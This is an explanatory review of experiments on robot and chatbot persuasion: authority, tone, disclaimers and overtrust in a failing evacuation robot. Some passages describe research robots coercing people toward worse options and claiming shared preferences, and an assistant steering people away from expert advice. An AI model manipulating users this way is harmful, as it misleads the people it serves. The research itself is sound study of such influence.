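When a robot gives advice instead of orders, researchers can measure its influence by comparing people's answers before and after they hear the advice. An experiment in Toronto found that a robot changed people's minds less when it was in charge than when it was only there to help, but a later experiment found that power made a robot more influential.

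### The Toronto experiment

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested 32 people with Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. They varied the robot's formal authority (its role) and its real authority (in this study, its control over money). According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the participants were 18 to 41 years old, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to each of the robot's roles.

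In the authority condition, Pepper was the experimenter. It called "please come in" when participants knocked, asked them to take a seat and welcomed them to its study. Saunderson watched by camera from outside the room. He recalled that most people looked uncomfortable for up to two minutes and glanced around for a human. In the peer condition, Saunderson ran the session himself and introduced Pepper as a helper.

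The tasks tested attention and memory, and were hard enough that people might want a second opinion. In one, participants listened to a string of directions (up, down, left, right) and had to work out where they had ended up on a grid. In *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Hopkin plays recordings from both conditions. With Pepper as a peer, a participant guesses row 6, column 1. Saunderson asks Pepper what it thinks, and Pepper suggests row 7, column 1. With Pepper in charge, the robot says it counted seven police stations and then itself asks for the participant's final guess.

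Each participant did three tasks twice. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, Pepper offered money for right answers in one round and imposed a financial penalty for wrong ones in another.

To score persuasion, the researchers measured how far the robot's suggestion had moved the final answer from the first one. With numerical answers, psychologists often do this with a ratio called the weight of advice:

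weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a participant first counts five police stations, Pepper suggests seven and she settles on six, the ratio is 0.5. It is 0 if she ignores Pepper and 1 if she adopts its answer. Popular Science reports the Toronto results as percentages:

| | Pepper as peer | Pepper in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Men | about 60% persuaded | about 25% persuaded |
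| Women | about 60% persuaded | about 45% persuaded |

A figure of 60% could mean that people moved 60% of the way towards Pepper's answer on average, or that they switched to it 60% of the time. Either way, moves towards right and wrong suggestions count equally.

People partly discounted the authoritative robot's advice, but by the end of the study, most of them had changed answers in line with its hints.

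The difference between men and women is much less certain than the difference between roles. If half of each group were men, only eight men and eight women had Pepper in charge. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 36 men and 36 women in the authority condition alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point gap between the sexes. It would need about 280 people in all to have the same chance of showing that the gap was larger in the authority condition than in the peer condition. Detecting the overall gap between the roles, about 25 points, would take about 24 people per group, and the study had 16.

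### Why might people resist a robot in charge?

Saunderson and Nejat offer three possible explanations: people may not have accepted Pepper as a legitimate authority, they may have seen its behaviour as dominant, or they may have felt that it threatened their autonomy.

Saunderson told Popular Science that legitimacy depends on a sense of shared identity and on trust. A student accepts a teacher's authority because they both want her to learn and she trusts the teacher to do the job well. Pepper had neither advantage, because it was "a bag of wires and bolts", as he put it, and most participants had probably never encountered a social robot before.

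Other studies fit this explanation. In an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues that Hou and colleagues review, people usually followed a human's instructions over a robot's, but they followed the robot when they considered it part of their own group and the human had little authority. In four studies of medical teams that combined humans and robots, Shanks, Mende and colleagues (2021) found that people were less willing to use a team led by a robot than one led by a human. People who more readily accept unequal power as normal were less reluctant.

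The dominance explanation has less support, because Pepper was polite in both roles. It said "please" and "feel free", and it introduced its count of the police stations with "Personally". Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* reports that participants called the authoritative Pepper "creepy" and "inhuman", but these words suggest they found it more strange than bossy. If Pepper seemed dominant, it was probably because it ran the session or docked people's money.

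A commanding manner can still do harm in other settings. Babel and colleagues (2024) led people to expect either an assertive or a submissive delivery robot, then had them evaluate one that tried to go first. People accepted the robot less when it violated their expectations by using a command or entering first. The interaction worked best when people expected an assertive robot and it asked politely before going first. This suggests that a robot can have high rank without sounding domineering, and that researchers should vary rank and manner separately.

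The third explanation is reactance, in which someone rejects Pepper's suggestion to prove she is free to, even if she suspects it is right. Saunderson thought this might explain the men's results, and cited a review of 70 studies which found that men tend to defy authority figures more than women do. He also called the idea "a bit speculative", which seems right given how few men took part.

Reactance and weak legitimacy should produce somewhat different behaviour. A person who doubts Pepper's standing should give its suggestion little weight, while a person who resents Pepper might move away from the suggestion, which would make her weight of advice negative. She should also report more anger. An average of 25% could come from a group in which everyone moved slightly towards Pepper's suggestion, or from one in which some people followed it and others moved away.

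Another, simpler possibility is that the researcher made the difference. In the peer condition, a researcher was in the room, vouched for Pepper and asked for its opinion in front of the participant, so ignoring the robot meant ignoring a helper the researcher evidently took seriously. In the authority condition, nobody vouched for Pepper, and participants were alone with an unfamiliar machine. The two conditions therefore differed in the robot's rank, in whether a researcher was present and in how the advice was delivered.

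To separate the effect of rank from that of a human's presence, an experimenter would need to add two groups to the Toronto design, for four in all. In one, a researcher would sit in the room and say, "Pepper is running the study today. I'm only here in case the equipment fails." In the other, a recorded message would introduce Pepper as a helper, and the participant would then be alone with it. If the peer had no advantage over the superior, either with a researcher in the room or without one, rank would not explain the Toronto result.

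The study also had no human adviser. Saunderson and Nejat say the robot's advantage as a peer is contrary to what happens between humans, but they base that comparison on earlier research with different tasks. People might also have discounted advice from a human stranger who ran this memory test.

### Rewards, penalties and prospect theory

Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. They therefore tend to avoid risk when choosing between possible gains but accept it to avoid a loss.

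In a common version of the theory, a gain of *x* dollars has a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2.25*x*^0.88. Ignoring the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, a certain gain of $5 is worth 4.1 and a coin toss to win $10 or nothing is worth 3.8, so a person takes the $5. A certain loss of $5 is worth −9.3 and a coin toss to lose $10 or nothing is worth −8.5, so the person tosses the coin.

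Saunderson and Nejat infer that participants saw the robot's suggestion as less risky than their own estimate. On this interpretation, participants took the safer option, Pepper's answer, when they could win money, and gambled on their own answer when they could lose it.

This is possible, but the theory fits the result only with an assumption that is itself inferred from the result. If penalties had made Pepper more persuasive, the theory could have explained that too, by assuming that people saw Pepper as the riskier option. A proper test would ask participants, before they chose, how confident they were in each answer.

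Another problem with the payment scheme is that prospect theory alone predicts no difference between the two rounds. Suppose a participant thinks her own answer has a 50% chance of being right and Pepper's has a 70% chance. Pepper's answer gives her a better chance of earning a dollar when right answers are rewarded, and of not losing one when wrong answers are penalized. She should choose it in both rounds, however much she hates losing, because neither option is a sure thing. Predicting a difference requires an extra assumption, such as that she finds her own odds vaguer than Pepper's, and that people avoid vague odds for gains but tolerate them for losses.

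The order of the rounds could also matter. The University of Toronto describes rewards as coming "first" and penalties "second", which may be the order participants met them in or just the order of the description. If rewards always came first, people might have relied less on Pepper in the second round because they had practised or grown tired of it. Giving half the participants the penalties first would control for this.

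Participants may also just have disliked a robot that took their money. Saunderson told Hopkin that they seemed very uncomfortable with a robot that was in charge and used its authority "in a slightly negative way". There was no round without payments, so the experiment can't show whether rewards increased Pepper's influence, penalties reduced it, or both. It also can't show that real authority in general makes a robot less persuasive, because Pepper controlled the money in both rounds.

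### When power makes a robot more influential

In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) studied people with both a human and a robot teammate. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), participants followed the teammate with authority significantly more, whether that was the human or the robot.

The result is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to robots in charge. If people simply refused to accept a robot as a superior, a human teammate with less power should have had more influence than the robot.

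However, the experiment measured something different from the Toronto one. With two advisers, a participant who hears conflicting suggestions has to favour one of them, and rank is a convenient way to choose. The leader may also have had more influence than the other adviser because the one without power lost influence, rather than because the leader gained any. In Toronto, Pepper competed only with the participant's own first answer. A robot leader could therefore be more persuasive than a human subordinate but less persuasive than the same robot would be as a lone helper.

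*Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024) found that changing an adviser's formal authority had no significant effect on people's decisions, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. In a separate study, Zhong gave an authority figure the power to decide whether to punish participants. This influenced participants by a similar amount whether the figure was a human or an AI, and led them to make worse decisions.

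A higher role was thus associated with less influence in one study, more in another and no detectable change in a third. *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such results vary because people comply with power only when they accept it as legitimate. CHI 2026 map, a website that reviews papers from the conference, describes the paper's three preregistered experiments, which involved 431 people in total.

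In the first two experiments, participants made allocation decisions online with a human and a virtual robot. Either the human or the robot had power as the leader, who controlled final decisions and bonuses. Cao and colleagues gave some participants a reason to see this power as legitimate, others a reason to see it as illegitimate, and the rest no explanation. The reasons concerned the leader's competence or the fairness of the procedure that had put it in charge. People complied more with the robot when its power seemed legitimate.

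The researchers varied legitimacy and compliance changed with it, so this experiment tests legitimacy directly and is better evidence than Saunderson's after-the-fact interpretation. According to the review, the manipulation was fairly weak, so a stronger one might have had a larger effect.

The third experiment gave participants no such reasons. They saw the robot leader as less legitimate than the human leader, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot. This is weaker evidence that perceived legitimacy affects compliance, since someone who dislikes taking instructions from robots may both rate the robot as illegitimate and ignore it.

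### Influence without authority

A robot can also influence people through rewards, threats or friendliness, whatever its rank. *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (Hashemian, Couto and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 90 people made a real choice between options while a robot used reward or coercion to try to talk them into the less desirable one. In the preliminary results, the robot got people to choose the worse option. They perceived it no differently whether it used reward or coercion, though the Toronto study might have led one to expect coercion to damage its reputation.

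Hashemian's doctoral project, *The Application of Social Power in Persuasive Social Robots* (2020), added expertise as a third strategy. Hou and colleagues conclude in their review that a robot's persuasiveness varied across these experiments with the kind of power it used, but that it remains unclear which kind works best.

Rewards are an awkward way to study persuasion, though. If a robot offers someone a gift for picking the worse of two options, she may pick it to get the gift without changing her opinion of the options. The Toronto experiment avoided this problem because participants earned money for being right, not for agreeing with Pepper.

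*Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) compared claimed expertise with friendlier approaches. A Pepper robot, controlled by a hidden operator, asked people to do a wrist exercise for tennis elbow and told them to do the best they could. They could stop at any time, and the session ended automatically after 30 repetitions. Everyone got the same instructions and encouragement, but the conversation beforehand differed.

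In the neutral version, Pepper gave facts about itself, local transport and the weather. To claim expertise, it described tennis elbow and said that physiotherapists had programmed it. To show goodwill, it asked people how they felt about the session and responded sympathetically. To show similarity, it asked about their exercise preferences and claimed to share every one.

| Conversation before the exercise | People | Average repetitions |
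|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts | 22 | 15.1 |
| Claimed expertise | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity | 20 | 25.3 |

Goodwill and similarity each produced about ten more repetitions than neutral conversation, a large effect. The true effect may be larger, because both averages were close to the limit of 30.

The difference between claimed expertise and neutral conversation was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that claiming expertise has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper, runs from about one repetition fewer to ten more, and the top of that range is as large as the effect of goodwill. People also rated the robot's expertise at 4.02 out of 5 before it had said anything about physiotherapists, which left little room for the claim to raise that rating. Only the expertise conversation discussed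 the exercise and what it treats, so it differed from the others in more than the robot's credentials.

An earlier experiment by Saunderson, described in Popular Science, supports the same conclusion. Emotional appeals such as "I'll be happy if you do this" worked better than rational ones such as "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer". Participants knew the robot had no such feelings, but the appeals still influenced them.

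Winkle and colleagues found something similar. About half of the people who saw the goodwill or similarity behaviour rated it as not very or not at all genuine. Ratings of the robot's credibility and likeability didn't differ significantly between the groups, and didn't correlate with how much people exercised. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because its goodwill items were too inconsistent to have measured a single attitude. The conversation may also have affected people without their noticing.

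Saunderson recommends that designers present robots as collaborative peers. This may well make robots more persuasive, but it wouldn't make users better at rejecting wrong advice. For example, Pepper's claim to prefer exercising outdoors has no bearing on whether thirty wrist turns are good for the elbow. *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* (Young, 2021), published in the same journal issue as the Toronto study, warned that human-like robots can be dangerously persuasive.

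### Can the results be reconciled?

Perhaps people obey a robot's orders but discount its advice. Someone may go on renaming files because a robot tells her to, and still trust her own memory over the robot's. The Toronto experiment offers a hint of this, since every participant finished the study with Pepper in charge even though its suggestions carried less weight. (Finishing isn't strong evidence of obedience, as nobody is reported to have asked to leave.)

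The Toronto experiment conflicts with the obedience experiments less than it seems to, because the obedience experiments mostly compared a robot in charge with a human in charge, whereas the Toronto one compared a robot in charge with a robot that was helping. People could obey robots less than humans but still quite often, and also prefer advice from a robot peer. None of the experiments described here had the same robot give both orders and advice in both roles, so this reconciliation is untested. It also can't explain why Hou, Lee and Jung got a different result from the Toronto study, because both measured influence on people's decisions.

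The source of the robot's authority may explain that difference better. Pepper announced that it was running its own study, so participants saw a robot claiming authority for itself. A team leader's authority is assigned, which gives the other members a reason to treat it as part of the arrangement. Cao and colleagues tested part of this idea directly and found that competence and a fair procedure increase compliance with a robot leader. The remaining step is to compare a robot that a team has appointed as leader with one that declares itself the leader, while keeping its competence and behaviour the same.

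The effects of punishment may depend on what the robot punishes. In the Toronto study, Pepper penalised wrong answers, so a participant who was sure of her own answer had no reason to adopt Pepper's. The threat of a penalty may only have made her like the robot less. In Zhong's study, the authority could punish people at its own discretion, so agreeing with it may have seemed safest even when it was wrong. That would explain why the power to punish increased the authority's influence and also made decisions worse.

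People's responses to a robot's advice might also depend on whether it seems to share their goals. Participants may see a robot as a teammate if it helps them earn money, but as an examiner if it docks their pay. The Toronto experiment varied rank and payments but not whether Pepper had a stake in the outcome, so it can't distinguish a dislike of penalties from a sense that the robot was on the opposing side. An experimenter could tell some participants that the robot's team loses money whenever the participant does, and have the robot penalise wrong answers in some groups and disagreement in others. Half of the robot's suggestions should be wrong, to test whether fear of a penalty makes people more likely to follow only its correct advice or its wrong advice as well.

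## Experiments on authoritative tone and disclaimers in chatbots

A chatbot claims most of its authority through its wording, since it has no visible signs of authority such as a uniform or a place at the front of the room. An employer or a teacher can also give it authority by putting it in charge of something.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) instructed language-model chatbots to sound either authoritative or submissive. They drew on research showing that people of high rank tend to ask fewer questions, say "we" more and "I" less, and use fewer hedges such as "perhaps". They told the authoritative chatbots to make flat statements backed by data, and the submissive ones to hesitate, apologise and ask questions. Under rules like these, an authoritative chatbot might write, "Take this tablet in the evening," and a submissive one, "Sorry, I may be wrong, but could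 the evening perhaps be better for this tablet?"

Both chatbots give the same advice. Hedging would be informative if the chatbot hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. But if a designer fixes the style in advance, right and wrong answers sound equally confident.

### Judging the source and judging the argument

Psychologists call the believability of a speaker or author *source credibility*, and usually divide it into expertise, which is being in a position to know the answer, and trustworthiness, which is being willing to give it honestly. A car salesman, for example, may know a lot about a car but not give honest advice about whether to buy it.

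A person can also judge the message itself, whoever wrote it. If a chatbot says a tablet is better taken in the evening because it causes drowsiness, she can ask whether that explanation makes sense.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two routes to persuasion. On the "central route", people think the arguments through, and any change of mind tends to last. On the "peripheral route", they rely on superficial cues, such as how expert the source seems, and the change tends to be temporary. People are more likely to take the central route when they care about the question and know enough to think about it.

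An experimenter can find out which route people are taking by varying the strength of the arguments and the expertise of their source. If people are weighing the arguments, strong ones should persuade much better than weak ones. If they are relying on cues, the source should matter more and the quality of the arguments less.

Under this model, authoritative chatbots are a particular concern because people often consult a chatbot about subjects they don't know, when they are least able to assess its arguments. Its tone may therefore influence them most when its mistakes are hardest to spot.

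### Warnings against an authoritative style

Metzger, Miller and colleagues tested tone and warnings together in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (CHI 2024). In their online experiment, 594 people encountered a mock-up of a chatbot. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's communicative style and whether people were told in advance that it might give inaccurate information. They measured trust in the chatbot and attitudes to the topic of the conversation.

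The advance warning had no detectable effect on trust, but an authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the agent more also had more positive attitudes toward the subject afterwards.

The null result for warnings is more informative than most null results from robot experiments because the sample was much larger. If half of the participants received the warning, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The warning therefore probably did not greatly reduce trust.

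It is less clear why the warning failed. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, lists this experiment among several that had trouble with checks on whether participants had taken in a disclaimer. Some people may not have absorbed the warning, while others may have understood it and decided that it didn't matter. Larger type might help the first group but not the second.

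The evidence that trust led to persuasion is also weaker than the evidence that style affected trust. The researchers chose which style each person encountered, so they can attribute the difference in trust to the style, but they couldn't control how much each person trusted the agent. Someone who already liked the subject might have trusted the agent because it spoke well of the subject, and she would also have reported a positive attitude at the end. Or the agent's arguments might have convinced her first, and she might have trusted it because it now seemed right. In either case, trust and attitudes would be correlated even if trusting the agent made nobody easier to persuade.

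To test whether trust causes persuasion, a researcher would have to change trust without changing the message. For example, they could tell some people that the agent had done well on similar questions and others that it had done badly. This test would still be imperfect, because a good record not only raises trust but also gives people a sensible reason to believe the agent.

And even if both links are causal, the effect of style on attitudes could be tiny. Suppose that an authoritative style raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of trust moves attitudes by 0.3. The style would then move attitudes by only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations through trust. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. (These figures are invented, but the multiplication is how such indirect effects work.)

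### A neutral assistant that persuaded more than a friendly one

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found a case where a chatbot's style changed persuasion but not trust, which suggests that trust doesn't explain the whole effect of style. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. In an assessment given to participants, experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

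Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, and did not openly contradict the experts or tell people how to decide. The neutral version answered the question in one sentence, gave three bullet points and encouraged the participant to re-evaluate the budget. A warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". A personal version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and a fourth version was both warm and personal.

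The neutral, impersonal assistant persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Adding both reduced it by only 3.6 points, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

Neither warmth nor personal references had a detectable effect on trust. When the analysis accounted for both kinds of trust, people who rated the assistant as more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less far. This makes it doubtful that a single, general kind of trust explains how a chatbot persuades. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the final decision and warn that the correlations do not show that trust is the mechanism.

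The chatbot's style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Among participants who first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval.

Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people defer to an AI over experts, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The experts made their case once, whereas the assistant spoke last, answered questions and had no opponent. A human consultant, or a printed list of the same counterarguments, might have changed just as many minds. There was also no right answer, so we can't tell whether the changes of mind were good or bad.

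The experiment had no authoritative version, so the result isn't evidence that an authoritative tone works better. A neutral assistant is somewhere between commanding and submissive. The neutral version may have seemed competent because it answered the question directly, or because the emojis made the warm version look unprofessional. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. The personal answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words added no information about the budget.

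The result still contrasts with the robot experiments, in which a peer had more influence than a robot in charge, and friendly conversation got people to do more wrist exercises. The task may explain the difference. Friendliness can encourage someone to keep exercising, but it doesn't help her judge whether a flood barrier needs a larger budget. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which competent but cold sources were more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones when people wanted to be accurate.

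### When sounding authoritative doesn't help

Metzger and colleagues' finding also doesn't extend to every way of claiming authority. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about money, health and AI. Half of the ratings were for paragraphs with phrases that appealed to authority ("experts recommend"), social proof ("millions of people") or urgency ("don't wait"). Trust averaged 3.90 out of 5 with these phrases and 3.97 without them.

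With 378 ratings, chance could easily produce that difference, so the phrases probably neither helped nor hurt much. Most participants had a master's degree, and Todkar suggests that such a technically literate group may have recognised the phrases as sales techniques. The study didn't test this explanation, because it had no comparison group with less technical literacy. It also combined three kinds of phrase in one condition, so if appeals to experts raised trust and "don't wait" lowered it, the average would hide both effects.

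The subject of the paragraph mattered more. Medical paragraphs averaged 4.15, against 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. Perhaps people trust medical language because they associate it with doctors. If so, a chatbot could gain authority just by talking about medicine.

The distinction between expertise and trustworthiness may help to reconcile these results. A flat statement can make a chatbot seem to know its subject. A command such as "Don't wait" might do that too, but it also suggests that somebody wants something from the reader, which makes the source seem less honest. In an experiment described by Henestrosa, 341 German speakers read two articles on climate change that supposedly came from an AI. Both contained the same facts, but one was neutral and the other used words such as "catastrophic" and "terrifying". Readers rated the neutral article almost one point more credible on a seven-point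 scale. Writers may therefore have more authority when they don't appear to be seeking it.

People may also react differently to a chatbot that sounds certain about a fact than to one that sounds certain about what they should do. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), a chatbot that gave direct feedback on people's behaviour provoked more reactance and lowered their intention to comply. "Go for a walk" threatens the listener's freedom in a way that the equally blunt "Walking lowers blood pressure" does not. If this distinction is right, an authoritative tone should increase acceptance of information more than compliance with instructions. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the chatbot's certainty about both facts and instructions within the same conversation.

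A more basic difficulty is that participants may not notice the authority that researchers have written into a chatbot. Genç and colleagues asked 193 people to identify the styles of their chatbots, and only 59% correctly recognised the authoritative or submissive style. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident even alongside an apology. In the main experiment, 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots and divided a virtual €10 between its wildlife charity and a charity of their own choice. The chatbots' overall personalities, which varied in authority, optimism and the use of emotional or rational appeals, did not affect how people divided the money. Because so many people failed to recognise the tone, this result is weak evidence about the effect of a clearly authoritative chatbot.

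Finally, an official tone may make some users more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) compared chatbots with different personas, including a formal one modelled on a health department and a friendlier one. One participant said of the formal chatbot, "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared." This effect would be useful if it were common, but the differences between the chatbots in how people handled right and wrong answers were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.68). The remark is therefore a reason to run a larger experiment, but not to make chatbots sound official.

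### What notes about an AI's weaknesses do

Metzger and colleagues warned people that the agent could make mistakes. *Always Check Important Information!*, a 2025 paper by Angelica Lermann Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle (reprinted in Henestrosa's dissertation), tested several such notes in three experiments. Participants first read a note about AI that writes text, then read articles on scientific topics that supposedly came from an AI, alone or with human help. The basic note explained what this kind of AI is. Other notes added its strengths, its limitations or, in the last experiment, both.

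| Year | Participants analysed | Main comparison | Effect on the article's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 341 | Strengths or limitations | None detected |
| 2022 | 409 | Basic note or limitations | None detected (*p* = 0.075) |
| 2024 | 512 | No note, basic, strengths, limitations or both | None detected |

The results for the author's credibility were less consistent. In 2022, when the text was attributed to an AI alone, the limitations note lowered the author's credibility by a little under half a standard deviation compared with the basic note. It had no such effect when a human had supposedly checked and revised the text. In 2024, however, the limitations note was associated with higher credibility. For articles attributed to an AI alone, readers rated the author 5.66 out of 7 after the limitations note and 5.25 with no note.

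Admitting weakness might make an AI seem less expert but more honest, and the two effects might roughly cancel out. Henestrosa suggests that information about a technology can itself act as a cue to credibility, and cites an older experiment in which people relied more on a decision aid after learning why it might err, even when they shouldn't have. One of Todkar's participants likewise said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

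But the higher credibility in 2024 may also come from the way the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded 154 people who failed a memory test about the note. Nobody who had received no note could fail a test about one. If careful readers give articles higher ratings, removing careless readers only from the groups with notes would make the notes look beneficial. The exclusions in 2021 were even larger: 284 people wrongly identified what their note had emphasised, almost as many as the researchers kept. (Some of them had read the basic note and thought that it emphasised strengths, so they weren't necessarily inattentive.)

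The exclusions make the null results on the articles' credibility more striking, because the notes didn't change how the remaining participants judged the text, even though they remembered them. Ordinary users, who don't have to pass a memory test, will probably be less attentive.

Todkar's experiment shows that asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them reveals little. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5 after every paragraph, including paragraphs without one. The average rating was 3.40 for disclaimers in bold type and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, and ratings did not differ statistically significantly between placements. Banners above the AI paragraphs averaged 3.11, only 0.01 less than no disclaimer. That difference is no evidence that users ignore familiar warnings, though Todkar interprets it as possible evidence and the suspicion is reasonable.

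The paper's title also says that disclaimers create overconfidence. The paper compares trust between subjects and between paragraphs with and without persuasive phrases, but not between paragraphs with and without disclaimers, so its results don't support that claim.

The facts in the article used in the 2022 experiment came from reliable sources, which were listed at the end, so a reader who believed it less because of the warning would have been making an error. The results therefore don't show that the readers were gullible. An experiment that uses only accurate material can show whether a disclaimer makes people more suspicious, but not whether it makes them suspicious of the right things.

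### What happens after the first session

All of these experiments lasted a single session, often around ten minutes. People who use a chatbot every day see the same disclaimer hundreds of times and may stop noticing it by the second week. They also find out that some of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Either experience could change how much its tone or disclaimer affects them, and a single session includes neither. A rating at the end of the session also doesn't show whether a change in attitude would last until the next day.

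A mock-up also leaves out most of what people do with a chatbot. Participants don't bring a problem of their own, and if the text is fixed, they can't ask the agent where it got a figure or whether it is sure. Yazan and colleagues used a working language model, but they still supplied a list of questions and told the assistant which side to take. People asking about their own rent or skin rash would have more reason to check the answer, but they might also be more anxious to believe a reassuring one.

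The participants had little to lose, since nobody in Harborview would drown and they didn't have to follow Todkar's advice about money. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who don't care about a question should rely more on cues such as tone, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect of tone on important decisions. But a user who doesn't understand an important decision may have to rely on tone anyway.

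The user population has also changed. In Henestrosa's 2024 sample, only 31% had ever used a large language model. In Yazan and colleagues' 2026 sample, 45% used chatbots daily and only 7 of 407 had never used one. The earlier readers may have learned something from a note about AI's limitations, but many of the later ones would already know that chatbots make things up and would learn nothing from a disclaimer.

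### Why a general disclaimer can't sort right answers from wrong ones

A disclaimer gives very little help even to a user who reads it carefully and believes it. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and shows the same disclaimer under every answer. Reading the disclaimer doesn't change the 80% chance that any particular answer is right. A user who thought the chatbot was infallible would learn that it can be wrong, but not which answers to reject.

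A warning that appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones would let the user save her doubt for the marked answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the warning appears on 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It would mark 18 wrong answers and 16 right ones. A marked answer would have a 47% chance of being right (16 out of 34), and an unmarked one a 97% chance (64 out of 66).

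Most users can't tell whether an answer is correct by looking at it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated how much they trusted chatbot answers before learning which were correct. They trusted correct answers only 0.084 standard deviations more than wrong ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 52% of the time.

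Users who know something about the subject do better. Participants in Wadhwa and colleagues' study followed 84.7% of the health chatbots' correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. Some participants already knew the answer, so these figures don't only reflect their response to the advice. Ideally, a disclaimer would prompt such users to apply their knowledge more critically.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to estimate how much that would help. Suppose each answer seems more or less plausible to the user, right answers seem more plausible on average, and she follows any answer whose plausibility is above some threshold. If the disclaimer only makes her more cautious, it raises the threshold. This produces blanket distrust, because she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

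Suppose she starts with the rates from Wadhwa and colleagues' study, and the disclaimer makes her cautious enough to follow only 75% of right answers. If her impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, she would then follow about 45% of wrong ones. For questions with two options, her final accuracy would be:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if the chatbot is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
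|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclaimer | 84.7% | 58.7% | 76% | 63% |
| After the disclaimer | 75% | 45% | 71% | 65% |

In this example, the disclaimer reduces the user's overreliance by almost 14 percentage points, but it makes her less accurate when she uses the better chatbot. The extra caution improves her accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 41% of the time. So it may not matter much that general disclaimers have so little effect on trust.

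This argument assumes that the user can judge the answer only by her own knowledge. If the disclaimer prompts her to consult a pharmacist or a reliable website, she gets new evidence that can separate right answers from wrong ones. A disclaimer that stays on the screen might be more likely to prompt this than one she saw before the conversation began, and a 2025 comparison of ways to improve reliance found that persistent disclaimers helped. But if the disclaimer is "always check important information", she still has to work out what needs checking. If she checks every answer from a chatbot that is 80% accurate, four out of five checks will only confirm what it said.

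## Experiments on whether people stop following an agent that errs

A general disclaimer doesn't identify which answers users should reject, but users might learn to distrust an agent without being warned if they see it make mistakes. Experiments with robots in 2015 and 2016 suggested that people often keep following a machine that has just failed. Later experiments with language models found that people can become wary of a bad adviser, but usually only after they find out which of its answers were wrong.

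### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after it had guided them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some of them, the robot entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it found the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

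The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. They all followed the robot, no matter how badly it had performed earlier.

People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

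The main problem is that it is hard to tell why people followed the robot. The hallway they had come through was full of smoke, which is a good reason to leave by another route, and there was no group without a robot to show how many would have done so anyway. The small sample matters less. If 20 people had seen the robot fail and all 20 followed it, the Wilson interval for the true rate would start at 84%.

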